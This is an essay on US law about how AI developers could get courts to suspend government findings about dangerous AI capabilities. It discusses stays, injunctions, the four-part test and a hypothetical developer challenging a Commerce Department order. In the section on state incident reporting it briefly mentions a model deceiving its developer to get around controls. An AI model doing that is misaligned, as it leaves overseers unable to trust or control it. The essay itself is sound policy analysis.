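# Stays and preliminary injunctions against government findings about AI capabilities

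## What a capability determination does and why the wait for review matters

A capability determination is a formal government finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a specified ability or risk, or has crossed a threshold for one, and it has legal consequences for the model's developer. The ability might be breaking into computer networks, helping an amateur make a pathogen, or doing AI research without human help. AI companies and outside researchers regularly test models for such abilities, but nobody has to act on a worrying score from those tests. After a capability determination, the developer may have to stop doing something that was previously allowed.

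The law behind the finding determines what a stay or injunction has to stop. The government might suspend the model's release, so that the developer cannot sell or publish it. It might restrict use by the developer's own staff, which can do just as much harm when a company relies on its unreleased models for research. It might require a licence that the developer has to wait for. Or agencies might drop the developer as a supplier. Government business was at stake in the lawsuits that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, brought in 2026, although that dispute did not depend on a capability determination.

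Who would make the finding is also unsettled. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for classifying models under a voluntary scheme. Three bills in Congress would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

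A developer that thinks the finding is unlawful can sue, but the court may take months or years to decide. Until then, the finding binds the developer unless a judge suspends it. No court appears to have ruled on a request to suspend a true capability determination, so lawyers must argue from rulings about other kinds of government action.

### Some procedural terms

An agency action is a rule, order, licence, sanction or similar decision of a federal agency. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the US statute that governs how agencies act and how courts review them. In judicial review, a court checks whether the agency kept within the law and reasoned sensibly from the evidence it had. A stay is an order that suspends the legal force of a government action, or of a lower court's judgment, while a court reviews it. An injunction orders a party to do or stop doing something, and a preliminary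 injunction does so before final judgment. Vacatur is a final court order that cancels an agency action, so that it binds nobody.

Stays and preliminary injunctions are forms of interim relief, meaning court orders that protect a party until the court decides the case. Vacatur comes at the end of the case, if the developer wins.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The closest thing to a capability determination in current federal law comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to build, among other things, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" ("frontier" usually refers to the most advanced models). The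 NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The order also provided for a voluntary framework for developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), this part of the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

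So the designation has most of the features of a capability determination. A named official finds that a model has crossed a threshold for a specified ability. But the designation lacks the legal consequence, because on paper a developer can decline to take part and release the model anyway.

A developer that wanted to contest a designation would have few means of doing so. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed to further obstacles: the record is classified, the designation has no defined standard, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding.

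Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. It predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without plausible statutory backing. That may well be right, but it depends on a developer suing and a judge acting quickly.

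Events in the same month show why that matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks after the Commerce Department had, in O'Brien's words, "effectively banned" Mythos 5, the government let Anthropic supply it again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved. It did so at the administration's request, and added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

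A ban on foreign users is not a capability finding, though officials' concern stemmed from Mythos's ability to find software flaws. The episode shows that the government can keep a model off the market, at least when the developer complies.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. He called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly say that a bill requiring approval before release would formalise what the administration already does.

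The administration has also sought promises from the companies, and in September six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the deal to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A court cannot suspend these commitments, because a company's promise is not an agency action.

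Binding duties come mostly from three states: California, New York and Illinois. Their laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends that approach as the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In California, according to Brookings, a developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before it releases or modifies a frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments.

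Developers must also report "critical safety incidents". KPMG's examples include a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. In California, developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, developers report to the Department of Financial Services.

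Illinois went further with a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first of the three to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and safety-framework duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. They may well produce the evidence for some later capability determination. But they are disclosure laws, and a developer that complies with them does not need an official to approve the model first.

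No federal statute yet lets an agency block a model based on a capability finding, and Congress has not passed the bills that would.

### How far AI moves while a court decides

Court review of an agency's decision takes months even in a fast case, and can take years if the loser appeals. The agency has to assemble the record of what it knew, each side writes briefs, and the judge hears argument and writes an opinion. When evidence is classified, the parties also dispute who may see it.

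*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models choose research experiments, provides one estimate of how much can change in that time. It splits the work between two agents to separate that skill from programming. The model under test reads a problem, describes an experiment, studies the result and designs the next one. A fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100, a processor widely used in AI work, with a budget of 40 processor-hours. The eight tasks cover AI research topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks with the same budgets and coding agent, at least two experts per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

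The main measure, the "compute multiplier", is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every 3 months (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

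If that rate held, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3) during a review lasting m months, or by 4 in six months and 16 in a year. The uncertainty also compounds. The factor for a year is about 5 at one end of the interval and more than 130 at the other, so 16 is a very uncertain estimate.

The three-month figure probably overstates the general pace of AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of the computing time it used. That score doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no significant acceleration. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a year of litigation.

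The tasks are also tidier than real research, with clean scores and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, though neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks. They classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found none with a structural component new to the literature. The benchmark also does not test the ability to choose which problems are worth working on, a large part of research skill.

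Even so, a court can easily end up ruling on an old model. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and by October Jaffe and Sherburn were testing Fable 5.1. A judge who took four months to rule on the June directive would have been writing about a model that already had a successor.

Delay can therefore decide the outcome in practice, whichever way the court finally rules. If the finding stays in force for a year before the court strikes it down, the developer regains the right to sell a model that many customers no longer want. If a judge instead suspends the finding at the start and the court upholds it a year later, whatever the government wanted to prevent will have gone on for a year, and the judgment cannot reverse it.

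The second problem is most serious when the ability is AI research, because a model that does research can help to build its successors. Some forecasters take seriously a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving AI software fast enough to sustain the process without new hardware. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, its probability of a runaway driven by better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and it assumes that progress on their small tasks carries over to the far larger experiments at the leading companies. Still, a government that believed even the lower number would have a reason to act before a court could hear the case.

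### The case of Developer A

In a hypothetical case, Congress has passed a statute that allows the Commerce Department to restrict an AI model on the basis of a capability determination. Developer A has built a model that its own staff use, and it plans to release the model to customers. The Department determines that the model can automate most AI research and orders Developer A to stop all internal use and cancel the release. Developer A sues the same day.

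## The kinds of interim relief and what each one suspends

Developer A wants to keep using its model while it challenges the Commerce Department's order. It can ask the Department to postpone the order or ask a judge for a stay or an injunction. The statute determines which court hears the request. Interim relief may help Developer A a great deal or not at all, depending on what the government did.

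### How a stay differs from an injunction

The Supreme Court explained the difference between a stay and an injunction in *Nken v. Holder* (2009, reproduced on FindLaw). Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon, wanted to remain in the United States while a court reviewed his deportation. Under a 1996 statute, courts could not "enjoin" a removal unless the person showed by clear and convincing evidence that the law prohibited it. The government argued that a stay was a type of injunction, so Nken had to meet that standard.

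Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed. An injunction commands an official, while a stay suspends the source of the official's authority to act, which in Nken's case was the removal order. A stay still prevents deportation, but only because officials have no order in force to carry out. Nken therefore had to satisfy only the ordinary four-part test for stays, which covers the chance of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, regarded a stay as a kind of injunction.

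Either a stay of the Commerce Department's order or an injunction against the Secretary of Commerce would probably satisfy Developer A. A stay suspends the order itself, so nothing forbids Developer A to use or release the model, just as before the order. An injunction leaves the order formally in force, but the Secretary would be in contempt of court for enforcing it.

The difference between an injunction and a stay could matter if another statute required the Pentagon to stop buying any model with such a finding against it. An injunction normally binds only the defendants and those acting with them, so the Pentagon might still rely on the finding. If the judge had stayed the finding itself, the Pentagon would have no finding in force to rely on. This is an inference from *Nken*, and no court is known to have applied it to a capability determination.

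### Asking the agency to wait

Section 705 of the APA (U.S. Code, 2011) lets an agency postpone the effective date of its own action during judicial review when it "finds that justice so requires". The agency does not have to find irreparable harm. Section 705 sets no deadline for the agency to answer a postponement request and requires no bond, and the postponement can last until the review ends. If the agency refuses, the developer's practical remedy is to ask a court for a stay.

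The Commerce Department has just issued its order, so it is unlikely to agree to a long pause. It might agree to a short one, perhaps to let staff move their work to another model or to give a judge time to read the court filings.

Some agencies also have an internal appeals process. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Administrative Procedure* (1946), the committee report on the bill that became the APA, an agency's rules can require people to use that process before they sue only if the decision has no force during the appeal. So unless Congress had provided for it, the Department could not enforce the order against Developer A while also requiring it to appeal internally before suing.

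### Going straight to a court of appeals

Most APA cases begin in a district court, but some statutes send challenges directly to a court of appeals. Reiter's *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* gives the Federal Power Act and the Securities Exchange Act as examples. If Congress wrote an AI statute the same way, Developer A would seek a stay under Rule 18 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

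Under that rule, set out in the Fourth Circuit's *Stay Pending Review* (2025), a challenger must ordinarily ask the agency for a stay first or show that asking would be impracticable. If an order shut down internal use on the day it arrived, Developer A would have a fair argument for skipping that step. Three judges usually decide the motion within days or weeks, though there is no fixed deadline, and they may require a bond. The stay normally lasts until they decide the case, and the losing side can ask the Supreme Court to step in.

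The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, used this route to stay a rule that narrowed when states could issue commercial driving licences to people who live elsewhere. It replaced a short administrative stay with a full one, over Judge Karen Henderson's dissent.

The power to grant such stays is older than the rule. In 1939 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let WCOL, a radio station in Columbus, Ohio, move to 1200 kilocycles and raise its power from 100 to 250 watts. WCPO in Cincinnati already used that frequency. Its owner, Scripps-Howard, appealed because the FCC had held no hearing, and asked the court for a stay. The FCC had never objected to such stays before, but it argued that the court had no power to grant one because the Communications Act did not mention stays in this type of appeal.

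Writing for the Supreme Court in *Scripps-Howard Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Frankfurter (1942) rejected the argument. He reasoned that review would be "an idle ceremony" if the situation changed irreversibly before the court could correct a mistake, so judges should assume that Congress left the power to grant stays in place unless it clearly took it away. He added that nobody has a right to a stay, even when the harm would be irreparable.

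If Congress passes an AI statute that doesn't mention stays, a developer and its opponents can both rely on this case. Scripps-Howard was trying to suspend a permission the government had given to someone else. A rival company or a safety group with standing to sue might do the same when an agency clears a model.

### A section 705 stay from a district court

If the statute does not name a court, Developer A would normally go to a district court, where a single judge decides. Developer A needs an agency action to challenge, and the president is not an agency under the APA, as Reiter notes. However, courts can usually review what agencies do to carry out a president's order.

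Suing too early is risky. In *Trump v. California* (2026), the Supreme Court suspended an injunction against an executive order on elections, describing the order as an internal directive that required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch. A developer would probably meet the same objection if it sued over Executive Order 14409 before the NSA had classified any of its models.

Section 705 gives the reviewing court more options than the agency has. The court may postpone the effective date or act "to preserve status or rights" until the review ends, but only as far as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. It may also attach conditions. A Massachusetts district court said in *VAM v. USCIS* (2026) that the test is the same as the one for a preliminary injunction.

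A judge may require a bond but doesn't have to. The U.S. House of Representatives report gave the example of security to cover the losses of people outside the lawsuit. Money would do little to address the danger that the Commerce Department has in mind, so a judge might prefer conditions on how Developer A runs the model. She could allow internal use but not release, restrict access to named staff, or require the company to let government testers in. These are guesses about how a judge would use the power.

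The wait for a ruling can be weeks or months. When the District of Columbia sued over the deployment of the National Guard, the last briefs on the government's motion to dismiss were filed on 17 October 2025, and the judge ruled on 20 November. She granted both a section 705 stay and a preliminary injunction, but delayed their effect for 21 days to give the government time to appeal (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

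On paper a section 705 stay lasts until the review is over, but the government can appeal, and several recent stays ended early. Three of them come from immigration cases:

- A judge postponed the end of "temporary protected status", a shield against deportation, for Syrians on 19 November 2025. An appeals court left the postponement alone in February, according to the Federalist Society. It ended on 25 June with the Supreme Court's *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), after seven months.
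- A similar order for Venezuelans lasted seven weeks, from 31 March to 19 May 2025. Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Judgment Issued by the United States District Court*, listed 14 orders in that case, eight of them about whether to suspend some other order. He was asking for one more.
- In the D.C. Circuit's *Make The Road New York v. Markwayne Mullin* (2026), the government won a full suspension on its third application, more than ten months after the district judge's stay.

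Seven weeks would hardly let Developer A plan a launch. Ten months might cover most of the model's commercial life.

### Restraining orders and preliminary injunctions

A temporary restraining order is the fastest relief a district judge can grant. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one within hours and, in a real emergency, without hearing from the other side. An order issued that way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees.

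Cobb (2026), a district judge in Washington, issued a restraining order and replaced it 28 days later with a section 705 stay. The case concerned a Homeland Security policy that required members of Congress to give seven days' notice before visiting immigration detention centres.

A preliminary injunction takes longer because the government must have notice and a chance to respond. The judge can hold a full evidentiary hearing before deciding whether to grant it, which could help Developer A if the dispute is about how the Department ran its tests. If granted, the injunction lasts until final judgment unless a court changes it.

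For both orders, Rule 65 by default requires the movant to post a bond to cover the costs and damages of anyone wrongly restrained. The judge sets the bond at an amount he or she considers proper, which in lawsuits against the government is often a token sum or zero.

Either side can immediately appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction. Restraining orders are usually too short to appeal, but appeals courts make exceptions for those that work like injunctions. Appeals courts have also heard appeals from section 705 stays in the immigration cases. An appeal does not by itself suspend the district judge's order, as the Fourth Circuit's *Stay or Injunction Pending Appeal* explains, so a government that loses must request its own stay.

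All of this can happen quickly. In late August 2026, the Postal Service issued a rule on envelopes for postal ballots. Within days a judge in Massachusetts blocked it with a restraining order, which she later converted to a nationwide preliminary injunction. On 14 September, in *United States Postal Service v. California* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to suspend the injunction. However, judges might feel less urgency about a product launch than about an approaching election.

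### Administrative stays

An administrative stay freezes matters, usually for days, while judges read an emergency motion. Appeals courts and individual Supreme Court justices can issue one, often without giving reasons or requiring a bond.

On 21 August 2026, Chief Justice Roberts issued a one-sentence order that kept an injunction against the new White House ballroom on hold, which let construction continue. In *Irreparable Harm, “Administrative” Stays, and the White House Ballroom*, Vladeck (2026) objected that a short pause in building work could not irreparably harm anyone. He also pointed out that the justices have never published criteria for administrative stays, apart from a 2024 concurrence by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about those that appeals courts issue. Without a settled test, a party asking a higher court to lift an administrative stay has little on which to base its argument.

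Administrative stays can last for months. In the D.C. Circuit's *J.G.G. v. Donald Trump* (2025), an administrative stay from 18 April was still in place on 14 November, when the judges extended it for seven more days.

An administrative stay could help or hurt Developer A, depending on what it suspends. If an appeals court freezes the Commerce Department's order, staff can keep using the model while the judges review the filings. If Developer A has already won in the district court, an administrative stay of that ruling brings the order back into force. In 2026, Garrett West proposed requiring court clerks to enter such a stay automatically whenever a government asks to suspend certain rulings against it, including some that set aside agency action. Under that proposal, the government could temporarily suspend some district court rulings against it by filing a motion.

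### When there is no licence to restore

So far Developer A has been fighting an order that forbids something. Suppose instead that the statute bans the release of any advanced model without a licence, and the Department refuses to give Developer A one. Suspending the refusal would not let Developer A release its model, because the ban comes from the statute and Developer A would still have no licence, just as it had none before the refusal.

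Frankfurter wrote in 1942 that a stay of an order denying an application "would in the nature of things ...". The APA did not change that. According to the U.S. House of Representatives report, a court may use section 705 in every situation except to grant an initial licence.

What a stay is worth therefore depends on what the government did:

| Government action | Effect of a stay |
|---|---|
| Orders the developer to stop using or releasing a model | The developer may use and release it again |
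| Revokes a licence | The licence comes back into force |
| Refuses to renew a licence | The old licence probably continues |
| Classifies a model as one that needs a licence | The developer needs no licence while the stay lasts |
| Refuses a first licence | None |
| Fails to decide on an application | None, though a court can order a decision |

Developer A would need a mandatory injunction, which orders a party to act. Courts grant these less readily than orders to leave things as they are, and commonly want a clear showing that the law and facts favour the party seeking one. Even a judge who thought the refusal unlawful would be more likely to order the Department to decide again by a certain date than to issue the licence, because courts correct an agency's legal errors but generally leave the decision itself to the agency.

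This would hurt AI companies more than broadcasters. A radio station can renew the same licence for decades, while a developer that replaces its model every few months would keep making first applications, where interim relief is weakest. The APA also protects existing licences by requiring an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing one, except in cases of wilful misconduct or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

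Developer A's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the classification that made the licence necessary, if the statute has that step. Congress could also avoid the problem by letting developers release a model unless the Department objected within, say, 60 days, because a court could then suspend the objection. The bill that requires approval before release would leave a refused developer with little interim relief. An order under the Homeland Security "kill switch" bill would be much easier to stay, unless Congress limited the courts' power.

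### Actions that have already taken effect

A capability determination might take effect as soon as an official signs it. Section 705 allows a court to "postpone the effective date" of an action, which raises the question of whether a court can postpone a date that has already passed.

In the cases on protected status, the judges ruled shortly before the status was due to end. Syrians were due to lose theirs on 21 November 2025, two days after the judge's order. Haitians were due to lose theirs on 3 February 2026, and the judge acted the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mullin v. Doe*. A developer that receives an immediate order can't get a ruling before it takes effect.

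The narrow reading follows ordinary English, in which something that has already happened cannot be postponed. A federal court in California applied it to an agency's own power in *Becerra v. Department of the Interior* (2017), when it held that the Department could not postpone a royalty rule that had taken effect weeks earlier. Just Security's *The APA Authorizes “Universal” Stays of Agency Action* argues that "postpone" presumably means the same thing for courts as for agencies. The article uses this argument for a different purpose, but it would help the government here.

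But section 705 also lets courts "preserve status or rights", a power it does not give agencies. Cobb quoted those words in March 2026 when she stayed a policy dated 8 January and postponed the dates of its "implementation and enforcement". The Supreme Court has also stayed rules after they formally took effect, including a 2015 rule on power-station emissions and the 2021 vaccination rule for large employers. Those stays are weaker evidence than they seem, because important compliance deadlines were still ahead.

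The broader reading is more convincing for courts. Otherwise an agency could escape section 705 by making every order take effect immediately, and Congress wrote the section to make judicial review effective. Still, a careful lawyer for Developer A would not rely on that reading alone. She would also ask for a preliminary injunction, as the District of Columbia did in the National Guard case, because a judge can order an official to stop enforcing a rule whether or not its effective date has passed.

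## The four-part test and how courts combine its parts

The judge will apply a four-part test whether Developer A asks for a stay or a preliminary injunction, though the two versions differ slightly. The parts are the developer's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it faces in the meantime (harm that a later victory or money could not undo), the harm that relief would do to others, and the public interest.

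### The two versions

The injunction test comes from the Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a dispute about naval sonar. The stay test comes from *Nken v. Holder*, a deportation case decided five months later. Chief Justice Roberts wrote both opinions.

| Part | Stay (*Nken*) | Preliminary injunction (*Winter*) |
|---|---|---|
| Merits | The applicant makes a strong showing that it is likely to succeed | The plaintiff is likely to succeed |
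| Irreparable harm | The applicant will suffer it without a stay | The plaintiff is likely to suffer it without an injunction |
| Harm to others | Whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties | The balance of equities tips in the plaintiff's favour |
| Public interest | Where it lies | An injunction serves it |

Judges rarely treat a "strong showing" differently from a likelihood of success, though it sounds harder to make. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts stated the stay test without the word "strong". He also included the condition that the justices must be likely to take up the case if the lower court rules against the applicant, which applies only in the Supreme Court.

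A plaintiff who wants an injunction must establish all four parts. For a stay, the first two are "the most critical", and the court considers the other two only if the applicant has satisfied the first two. A chance of success that is merely "better than negligible" is not enough.

Developer A must satisfy the test to win relief from a district judge. If it succeeds and the government appeals, the burden shifts to the Commerce Department, which must show that it is likely to win its appeal and will suffer irreparable harm while it waits. Both stages arose in *Doe v. Noem* (Kennelly, 2026), a case about temporary protected status for people from Myanmar. In January, Kennelly, a district judge in Chicago, used section 705 to postpone the end of that protection. In March he refused to suspend his own order because the government now had the burden and had not met it.

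### Whales, submarines and likely harm

In 2007 the Navy began a series of 14 training exercises off southern California, using a type of sonar that sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echo from submarines too quiet to hear. At least 37 species of marine mammals live in those waters. The Navy concluded in a 293-page assessment that the exercises would have no significant environmental effect, so it did not prepare the fuller study that federal law requires for major projects. Conservation groups sued.

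A district judge eventually allowed the exercises under six conditions. The Navy contested two of them, which required it to shut down the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards and to reduce the sonar's power when sea conditions carried sound unusually far. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld both. Under its precedents, a plaintiff with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

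The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too lenient. Roberts reasoned that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy, available only on a clear showing that the plaintiff is entitled to it, so harm must be likely, not merely possible. This makes sense because nobody has yet proved that the defendant broke the law. If a possible injury were enough, almost any plaintiff with a good argument could stop a government programme for months.

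However, the outcome did not depend on that point, because Roberts held that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the plaintiffs' interests even if harm to the animals was likely. He never decided whether the Navy had broken the law. He relied on sworn statements from senior officers, including Admiral Gary Roughead, then head of the Navy. The Ninth Circuit had dismissed their concerns as speculative because the Navy had never trained under the new restrictions. Roberts replied that such experience is nearly always lacking when a plaintiff wants to change what a defendant does. He thought the lower courts should have deferred to the officers' "specific, predictive judgments", and that the Navy did not have to wait for relief until it was unable to train its forces.

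So the plaintiffs had to show that the harm they feared was likely, while the Court largely accepted the government's forecast based on the officers' statements. In Developer A's case, the government would probably submit a similar statement from a senior security official about what malicious actors could do with the model.

*Winter* has limits that Developer A could use. Roberts wrote that military interests do not always prevail. The officers were also describing their own training, which the Navy had conducted in those waters for 40 years. No official has comparable experience of automated AI research.

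The government could answer with another passage, in which the Court found it relevant that sonar training was not a new activity "with completely unknown effects on the environment". A model that can do most AI research arguably is new and has completely unknown effects. But Roberts was discussing a statute that requires agencies to study the effects of their own projects, so the passage is only loosely relevant to a private company's model.

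Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, drew different numbers from the same Navy assessment. The majority mentioned eight physical injuries a year to common dolphins and 274 temporary disturbances of beaked whales. Ginsburg counted 564 physical injuries and about 170,000 disturbances. The numbers differed partly because the Navy, as a precaution, classified every predicted effect on beaked whales as a physical injury. Lawyers could argue similarly over a test report on an AI model, where a cautious scoring rule can determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

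### When the government is the opponent

In *Nken*, Roberts treated the last two parts of the test as a single question when the government opposes the applicant. A judge can weigh a private defendant's possible loss of money or customers separately from the public's interests, but the Commerce Department has no such private stake. Any harm it suffers from a stay is harm to the public it acts for, so counting both would count the same harm twice.

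The public interest can weigh for or against the government. Roberts rejected some courts' assumption that the government loses nothing when one more person stays in the country during an appeal. He said the public always has an interest in the prompt enforcement of removal orders, and a stronger one if the person is dangerous. But he also recognised a public interest in preventing wrongful removals. By analogy, Developer A could not argue that suspending one order about one model is trivial, and the Department could not treat enforcement as the only public interest, because the interests of hospitals or security teams that rely on the model would count too.

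The strength of the case also affects this part of the test. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit said in *League of Women Voters v. Newby* that there is generally no public interest in perpetuating unlawful agency action. A judge who thinks the order is probably unlawful will therefore give less weight to the government's interest in enforcing it. That reasoning is harder to accept when the order may be unlawful but right about the danger.

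### A checklist or a sliding scale

Suppose Developer A faces serious irreparable harm but has only a fair argument that the finding is unlawful. A court that requires Developer A to satisfy each of the four parts separately would deny relief, but a court that uses a sliding scale could grant it, because great harm can make up for a weaker case. Courts disagree about whether they can still use the sliding scale after *Winter*.

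The leading decision in its favour is *Alliance for Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (Fletcher, 2011). The Forest Service planned to sell timber from a burned area of a national forest in Montana, and an environmental group wanted to stop the sale. A district judge, citing *Winter*, refused an injunction, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2010), a case summary from the environmental law publisher ELR, explains that the group had raised serious questions about the agency's "Emergency Situation Determination", which had let logging start without the usual internal appeals. The case is a useful parallel for AI because the agency had declared an emergency in order to act sooner, and the court examined whether there was one.

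Under Fletcher's test, a plaintiff needs only "serious questions going to the merits" if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. The plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction serves the public interest. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes this as requiring a lesser showing of likely success from a party that will suffer substantial harm. Since *Winter*, however, even an excellent legal argument cannot make up for harm that is merely possible.

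Ginsburg defended the sliding scale in her *Winter* dissent. She wrote that courts of equity had never required a fixed amount of probable success or injury, and that she did not think the majority had changed this. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, took the stricter view in his *Nken* concurrence. He wrote that courts must require a showing of both likely success and irreparable harm, even when the showing on one is strong.

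Appeals courts have divided along similar lines:

- The Fourth Circuit abandoned its sliding scale in *Real Truth About Obama v. FEC* (2009).
- The D.C. Circuit suggested in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), a case about funding for embryonic stem-cell research, that likely success is probably a separate requirement. It did not need to decide, and later panels have repeatedly left the question open.
- The Second Circuit, which covers New York, kept a "serious questions" test. But it generally refuses to apply that test when the government is acting in the public interest under a statute, which would exclude most challenges to a capability determination.

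The Supreme Court came close to addressing the issue in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). Starbucks had fired workers in Memphis who were organising a union, and the National Labor Relations Board asked a court to order their reinstatement while the Board heard the case. The labour statute allows any temporary relief that a court considers "just and proper". The lower courts had used a two-part test, under which they decided whether there was reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks broke the law and whether an injunction was just and proper. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, held that the ordinary four-part test applies unless Congress clearly replaces it. He objected that the Board could show reasonable cause with little more than a non-frivolous legal theory.

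Under *Starbucks*, an AI statute that merely told courts to grant "appropriate" interim relief would probably leave the four-part test in place. The government would also have to meet that test if it had to ask a court to stop Developer A instead of issuing its own order. The decision did not mention the sliding scale, and Ninth Circuit judges have continued to use it. Still, the requirement of a clear showing of likely success fits the checklist better than the sliding scale.

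The choice of court therefore matters, but perhaps less than it seems. A sliding scale would help Developer A get past a difficult scientific dispute, but the company would then have to show that the hardships tip sharply in its favour, while the government described a possible catastrophe. A narrow request, such as permission for a few named employees to keep using the model, would have a better chance.

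The government could use a sliding scale too. In *Leiva-Perez v. Holder* (2011), the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar trade-off for stays. By inference, an agency that lost in the district court could argue that the danger makes up for a weaker case on appeal, but no court is known to have applied this reasoning to an AI model.

### Judging a technical forecast from a thin record

In an APA case, a judge considers whether the agency's finding was "arbitrary and capricious" rather than deciding for herself how dangerous the model is. A finding fails that standard if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or did not explain its reasoning. At the interim stage, the judge must predict whether the finding will fail, often before the agency has assembled its documents. If Developer A sues on the first day, the judge may have only the order, a few sworn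 statements and a classified annex that the company's lawyers cannot read.

The government's best precedent is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of nuclear waste when it licensed power plants. It assumed that certain long-lived waste would never escape from permanent storage, although no such storage existed yet. The D.C. Circuit held that this assumption did not properly account for the uncertainty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

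If the Department relied on a benchmark like TasteVal, Developer A could object that the confidence interval is very wide and that eight small tasks reveal little about research at a leading company. Those criticisms are scientifically reasonable, but if the Department had acknowledged them and explained why it was acting anyway, *Baltimore Gas* suggests that Developer A would probably lose on this point.

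O'Connor's deference depended on what the Commission had done. It had disclosed the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose, alongside other estimates that probably overstated the releases. It had also worked on the rules for years and held hearings. A finding that a new office made in a week, without error bars, would deserve less deference. Developer A could point to that omission without having to prove that its model was safe.

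Procedural faults are easier to prove early because a few documents can be enough. In the Myanmar case, the statute required the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult other agencies before ending the protection. The record contained a short email exchange in which a State Department official confirmed that the department had no foreign policy concerns. A Homeland Security official then copied in a colleague "so the State consultation makes it into the memo". Kennelly concluded that this was not a real consultation. He did not need to decide how dangerous Myanmar was, and he said he had not weighed the evidence on conditions there himself. His order shows how a court can use this method, but it should not be read as settled law, because the Supreme Court ended a similar postponement for Syrians three months later.

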